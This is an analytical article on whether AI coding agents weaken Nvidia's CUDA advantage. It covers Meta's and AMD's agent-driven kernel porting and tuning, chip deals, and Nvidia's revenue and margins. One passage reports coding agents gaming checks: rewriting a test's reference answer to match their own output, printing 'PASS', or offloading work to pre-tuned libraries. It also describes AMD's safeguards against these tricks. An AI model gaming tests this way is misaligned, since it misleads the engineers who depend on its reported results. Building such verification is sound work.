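Agents also tune kernels. Meta's engineers identified what made important kernels slow on AMD's chips and wrote the fixes down as "skills", each with a code template and a description of when it applies. An agent profiles a kernel, matches the problem to a skill, and tests the new version on production data. One of these kernels relates a user's past actions to one another, and its backward step took twice as long on AMD's MI350X as on Nvidia's B200. The agent found that many threads were adding to the same total and rewrote the kernel to collect the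 sums locally. This cut the time from 32 to 14 milliseconds, making the AMD chip 15% to 20% faster than the B200 on that kernel and speeding up training of the whole model by 25%.

Meta then compared complete training runs of ten production models on equal numbers of each chip. The MI350X's throughput ranged from 82% to 130% of the B200's, with a geometric mean of 101.2%. Both chips used the same batch sizes, so the average doesn't reflect the advantage of AMD's larger memory. With bigger batches, one model's throughput on the MI350X rose from 94% to 110% of the B200's.

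Meta capped the AMD chip at 1,000 watts and Nvidia's B200 at 750, although the standard B200 runs at 1,000. Other buyers may get more from a B200 than Meta did. Zhang and colleagues concede that the B200 does more work per watt, but say that electricity is a small part of the total cost and that the AMD chip is cheaper overall.

The agents account for only part of this result. Engineers redesigned one model's training to use the extra memory, with larger batches, less recalculation and tables moved onto the GPU, which made it 1.26 times as fast as the direct port. Kernel work raised that to 1.5 times, a further gain of about 19%, and people did some of that work. They also improved AMD's library for exchanging data between chips, cutting the time it took from twice that of Nvidia's library to within 10% to 15% of it.

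Recommendation models are also a favourable case for AMD because they spend much of their time looking things up in memory. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in language models, took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X as on the B200. Part of the gap comes from a number format that AMD's chip has to emulate and that newer models use less, but Nvidia's matrix library is also more mature. Meta has trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but has not published a comparison with Nvidia's chips for those models.

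### Checking what agents write

Bing Xu, whose last chip-software start-up Nvidia bought, told The Next Web that "verification is the biggest bottleneck" now that agents can write so much code so quickly. He expects verification to become the next moat.

AMD's experience with its agents supports Emanuel on how difficult this work is. GEAK writes and tunes kernels. Another program, Hyperloom, finds the kernels that slow down a whole model, runs GEAK on them, and accepts a change only if the model runs better. Shan and colleagues found that a meaningful share of the engineering went into preventing false results. At one point, GEAK was timing the original kernel instead of the agent's new one. AMD also added a mode that discards an agent's changes to the test files, because an agent could otherwise rewrite the reference answer to match its own. A companion tool called Apex looks for code that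 simply prints "PASS". It also bans calls to certain ready-made libraries, so that an agent can't appear to improve a kernel by passing the calculation to one that AMD's engineers had already tuned.

AMD's *GEAK V3* reports average speed-ups of 3.02 times on 16 HIP kernels and 2.22 times on 17 Triton kernels, with tests for correctness and speed fixed in advance. On 12 kernels in FlyDSL, another language for AMD's chips, the gain was only 6%. These figures compare each kernel with its earlier version on the same AMD chip, so a large gain can mean that the earlier version was poor. One kernel for processing laser-scanner data had run a search on a single thread, and it became 14 times as fast after GEAK split the search among many threads.

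Unintentional errors may be harder to catch than cheating. The AMD setup that still lowered DeepSeek-R1's mathematics score in July had earlier made the model score zero, even though it wrote fluent text. Shan and colleagues explain that one kernel had failed to clear a piece of memory before using it, and that the problem appeared only at small batch sizes, when few requests ran at once. A test of that kernel at larger sizes could easily have missed it.

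Companies other than Nvidia can also do this verification. Meta trained tens of models on both makers' chips and found that the final training error differed by no more than 0.3%. It could make this comparison because it owned both kinds of chip and already had working models. A small company can now get its CUDA kernels ported cheaply, but it may lack the tests to confirm that the ported versions are correct.

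### Getting from code to a fast system

Chris Lattner thinks the excitement about coding agents is "very overblown". He told The Next Web that writing code is a small part of building software and that the hard part is tuning it for production. He added that few people write software for AI chips, so agents have few public examples to learn from.

Meta's experience supports Lattner's view of the work as a whole. Besides porting kernels, its engineers had to build monitoring tools and track down chips that silently produced wrong numbers. But Lattner underestimates what agents can do about tuning. Meta gave them that job, and they came close to expert performance in about a tenth of the time. The shortage of examples is also less serious when engineers can write down what they know, as Meta did with its skills. AMD has an advantage here because it publishes the source code of its compiler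 and most of its kernels, so agents can read and change the kind of software that Nvidia keeps closed.

Smaller teams have also benefited. Shan and colleagues use agents to get new models running on several makers' chips on the day the models are released, and to fix faults in the open-source programs that serve those models. They say their team of two and a half engineers could not have worked at that pace three to six months earlier. The agents save a lot of specialist labour, but people still guide them.

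### Keeping up with Nvidia

The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu accepts that AI will make existing software cheaper to match but denies that this removes Nvidia's advantage. He argues that as a market grows, each small improvement in speed is worth more, so companies spend more on finding it. He compares GPU software with web browsers. A programmer could now match a browser from the 2000s with less than a thousandth of the original labour, yet Google spends far more on Chrome than companies spent on browsers then. He also does not think that access to the same AI models gives everyone the same costs, because the best results also require computing power, good tests and well-built tools around the model.

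AMD's shortage of chips for its own developers supports Besiroglu's argument about costs. An engineer used to need a couple of machines for testing, but may now direct dozens of agents that each need GPUs to run their code. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity for this purpose, so AMD can't make full use of agents even when both companies have access to the models.

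The comparison with browsers is weaker because browser makers can keep adding features, while a kernel can't run faster than the chip's arithmetic and memory allow. As a well-known kernel approaches that limit on Nvidia's chips, further spending brings smaller gains, and a rival can catch up. Meta's results on recommendation models fit this pattern. Nvidia can keep its lead only if new models and new ways of serving them keep creating work that nobody has optimised yet, as happened when inference spread across many machines.

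A rival doesn't have to match Nvidia's best software either, if its chips are cheap enough. For the customer in the earlier break-even example, Besiroglu's argument would hold only if Nvidia's extra spending pushed the rival's relative speed down to about 0.7. Even Besiroglu is not optimistic about Nvidia in the long run, partly because its biggest customers are all trying to make substitutes for its GPUs.

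Nvidia has the same tools as its rivals and uses coding agents to build CUDA faster. Agents can therefore make it easier to move existing code away from Nvidia while also helping Nvidia produce new libraries that customers don't want to give up. Nvidia says developers rely on CUDA's libraries more every year.

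## What chip buyers did and how Nvidia's sales fared

Moving code off Nvidia's chips became much cheaper in 2026, at least for companies with good engineers and tests. Nvidia's revenue doubled over roughly the same period. Whether these facts conflict depends on why customers were buying from Nvidia.

### What holds customers

If CUDA is a large part of what keeps customers with Nvidia, as Emanuel thought, a big customer whose code runs on several makers' chips can leave or use the threat of leaving to get a lower price. Anthropic comes closest to having that freedom. In AMD's announcement of its 2026 deal with Anthropic, Anthropic's Tom Brown said that using a range of hardware lets the company match each job to the right chip.

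Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, put more weight on the number of Nvidia GPUs already in use. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which Lockwood excerpts, he called this installed base "the single most important part of an architecture", because developers want their software to reach many people. It also matters to companies that rent out chips, because almost any AI company can run its existing code on a rented Nvidia GPU. A building full of AMD chips would suit fewer tenants and so be worse security for a loan. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), managers stressed that lenders will finance the company's systems because other customers can reuse them. Easier porting should eventually weaken this advantage, since tenants who can move their code will rent whichever chips cost least.

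Others think CUDA was never Nvidia's main advantage. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, the analyst Kerravala (2026) attributes Nvidia's advantage to the combination of its systems, software and supply chain. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who predicted CUDA's decline in 2023, now argues that the CUDA moat "was never really about CUDA", according to Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. He thinks the largest gains come from designing the model, the kernels and the chip together. For example, DeepSeek shaped its model's experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and TPUs struggle to run the model. A coding agent can port the kernels, but it can't change the shape of a trained model.

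Nvidia also sells much more than GPUs. Its newest racks, called Vera Rubin, combine them with Nvidia's own processors and networking. Nvidia estimates its potential revenue from each gigawatt of data centre at about $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. It reserves parts and factory capacity for the racks far in advance. These supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

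In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang whether Nvidia would become a commodity business too if AI made software cheap. Patel's reasoning was that Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, and other companies make the hardware. Huang began his answer by saying that something still has to turn electrons into tokens. If he is right that the value lies in that conversion, CUDA could lose most of its advantage without Nvidia losing many sales.

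### Orders for other chips

AI companies now measure large orders by the electrical power the finished data centres will draw, in gigawatts. Nvidia expects a planned 4.25-gigawatt site to hold about 1.5 million of its GPUs, or about 350,000 per gigawatt.

OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to take 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years (OpenAI, 2025). That month, Anthropic said it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and Amazon said it had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running in a cluster built for Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic*, Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon is for 5 gigawatts. Meta signed an agreement with AMD in February 2026, and Anthropic signed one in July.

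| Buyer and chip | Announced | Size | Schedule | Financial tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW | First GW from second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Anthropic, Google TPU | October 2025 | Up to 1 million chips | Over 1 GW during 2026 | Google is an investor in Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Amazon Trainium | In use by October 2025, expanded since | 5 GW | Nearly 500,000 chips running in October 2025 | Amazon is an investor in Anthropic |
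| Meta, AMD | February 2026 | 6 GW | First GW from second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Anthropic, AMD | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | First GW from first half of 2027 | AMD to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

At the end of 2026, AMD had yet to deliver most of the 14 gigawatts it has promised these three customers. Anthropic already uses some of AMD's older MI355X chips. Meta trains its recommendation models on MI350Xs that draw only tens of megawatts, around 1% of what it has ordered. By contrast, Amazon had a very large number of Trainium chips in use before it or Google released their new PyTorch software.

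So far, the same customers have added other suppliers while also buying more from Nvidia. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, twice its order from AMD. NVIDIA (2026) announced in February that Meta would deploy millions of Nvidia GPUs. Amazon, which has its own chip, is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028.

### Shares, investments and shortages

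AMD gave OpenAI a strong financial reason to buy its chips. The warrant lets OpenAI acquire up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of AMD, for a cent each. OpenAI receives them in stages as it buys more chips, provided AMD's share price reaches certain levels and OpenAI meets technical and commercial milestones. At an assumed price of $250 a share, the whole warrant would be worth $40 billion, or about $6.7 billion for each of the 6 gigawatts, a sixth of what Nvidia hopes to earn from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin. Meta's warrant covers the same number of shares.

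These terms can support either side of the argument about lock-in. AMD may have offered so much because leaving CUDA was still expensive and risky for customers. But a company entering a market often has to offer its first big customers a good deal, whatever software they use.

Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs and is guaranteeing some of their obligations. It expects the labs it supports to provide about a quarter of its business next year. Because Nvidia helps finance these labs, their orders are a poor measure of how much they depend on CUDA.

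According to Podcast Digest's *Jensen Huang*, a summary of his April interview, Huang said that Anthropic accounted for all the growth in Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips and was "a unique instance and not a trend". He regretted not having understood earlier that Anthropic needed billions of dollars that venture capitalists would never provide. Google and Amazon did invest, and Anthropic became a major user of their chips.

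Huang had an interest in playing down his competitors, and "all" is an exaggeration. Google trains its own models on TPUs, and Deepgram moved speech recognition to Trainium because it was cheaper. But if he is roughly right, much of the demand for these chips began with an investment. Software still mattered, because Anthropic had to get its models to run well on the chips before it could use them.

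Another reason to buy elsewhere is that Nvidia can't make enough chips. In August 2026 its customers' forecasts implied that its sales could double in the next financial year, but Nvidia expected to supply only enough for growth of about 70%, a figure it raised to 75% in November. A company that prefers Nvidia's chips may buy AMD's because they are available. Brown gave capacity as a reason for Anthropic's AMD deal. A shortage can make portable code more valuable even to customers who prefer CUDA, because such code helps them buy from AMD instead of waiting for Nvidia.

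Governments have largely determined which chips Chinese companies buy. US export controls limit what Nvidia may sell in China, and the H200 chips it shipped to Chinese customers in the quarter to July 2026 brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia assumes no sales of AI chips to Chinese data centres in its forecasts. Chinese companies that buy from Huawei are often choosing from what is available to them.

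DeepSeek's reported move to Huawei was at first partial. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried and failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, then gone back to Nvidia's for training while still trying to use Huawei's for inference. According to summaries.pages.dev's *Jensen Huang*, Huang said in his April 2026 interview that it would be "horrible" for American technology if DeepSeek's models ran first on Huawei hardware. He also argued that export controls may have sped up China's chip industry. If so, the controls could weaken CUDA in the long run by giving Chinese programmers a reason to build the software that Huawei's chips lack, even though CUDA's quality had nothing to do with the original decision.

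### What the sales figures can show

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January. The table gives its reported results and its forecast for the current quarter. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products.

| Period | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Year ended January 2025 | $130.5 billion | 75.0% |
| Year ended January 2026 | $215.9 billion | 71.1% |
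| Quarter ended October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| Quarter ended October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |
| Quarter ending January 2027 (forecast) | About $130 billion | 71% to 72% |

Nvidia reported that data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier. If Emanuel's essay is read as a forecast of falling sales, it was badly wrong. But a supplier can lose its hold on customers and still grow if the market grows fast enough. If spending on all AI chips had tripled in that year, for example, Nvidia's share would have fallen to 70% of its earlier level while its revenue more than doubled.

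Market share would be a better measure than revenue, but it is hard to calculate. Google uses many of its TPUs itself without pricing them, so a share of chip sales would omit them and make Nvidia look stronger than it is. Counting chips is no easier, since one maker's chip may do several times the work of another's.

In the October quarter, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, and $47.5 billion to everyone else. The second group includes start-ups, governments, ordinary companies and "neoclouds", smaller firms that rent out AI chips. Sales to that group rose 195% in a year. The published totals imply that sales to hyperscalers rose about 71%.

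This is the pattern to expect if CUDA still keeps smaller customers with Nvidia while large ones have begun to use alternatives. But Huang explained the growth by saying that smaller customers don't buy custom chips and need someone to build them a complete system, which would be true even if their software were perfectly portable. The two groups also overlap, because hyperscalers rent extra capacity from neoclouds. Between July and October 2026, as Vera Rubin arrived, sales to hyperscalers grew about 23%, compared with 19% for other customers. Some of the earlier difference may have come from which customers Nvidia could supply.

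Nvidia's share price is no better a guide to whether CUDA's advantage was eroding. It fell in January 2025 on the news about DeepSeek, and Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, links its fall in November 2026 to Huang's resignation.

### What margins can show

If Nvidia cuts its price to keep a customer, its revenue may still rise because the customer buys more chips, but its margin falls. In the earlier break-even example, the margin falls from 75% to about 71%.

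Nvidia's margin did fall by almost that much in the year ended January 2026, but about half of the fall came from an export rule. In early 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, which left the company with stock and orders it could not use. Nvidia reported a margin of 61.0% for the quarter to April 2025, or 71.3% without the H20 charges. Those charges came to about $4.5 billion and account for roughly 2 of the 3.9 percentage points the margin lost over the full year. Margins then rose each quarter, reaching 75.0% by January 2026, whereas customers with growing bargaining power should have pushed them down.

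Nvidia attributes the lower margin it forecasts for early 2027 to a different cause, the sharp rise in memory chip prices, and Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* agrees. Nvidia is raising its own prices in response. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that customers have been notified of increases above 15% on some servers.

A margin can fall even when customers pay all of an extra cost. Suppose a system sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, so the margin is 75%. If memory adds $3.50 to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by $3.50, it still earns $75 on each system, but the margin falls to 75 ÷ 103.5, or 72.5%, the middle of the range Nvidia expects for the year ending January 2028. A better sign of weaker lock-in would be a fall in the dollars Nvidia earns for the same amount of computing, beyond the usual decline as chips improve.

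Nvidia's margins so far show no sign that large customers have used portable code to force its prices down. But margins are a weak test of this while chips are scarce, because a customer that could easily run its models on AMD's hardware has little bargaining power if AMD has no chips to spare. Nvidia expects its own supply to remain short until at least January 2028.
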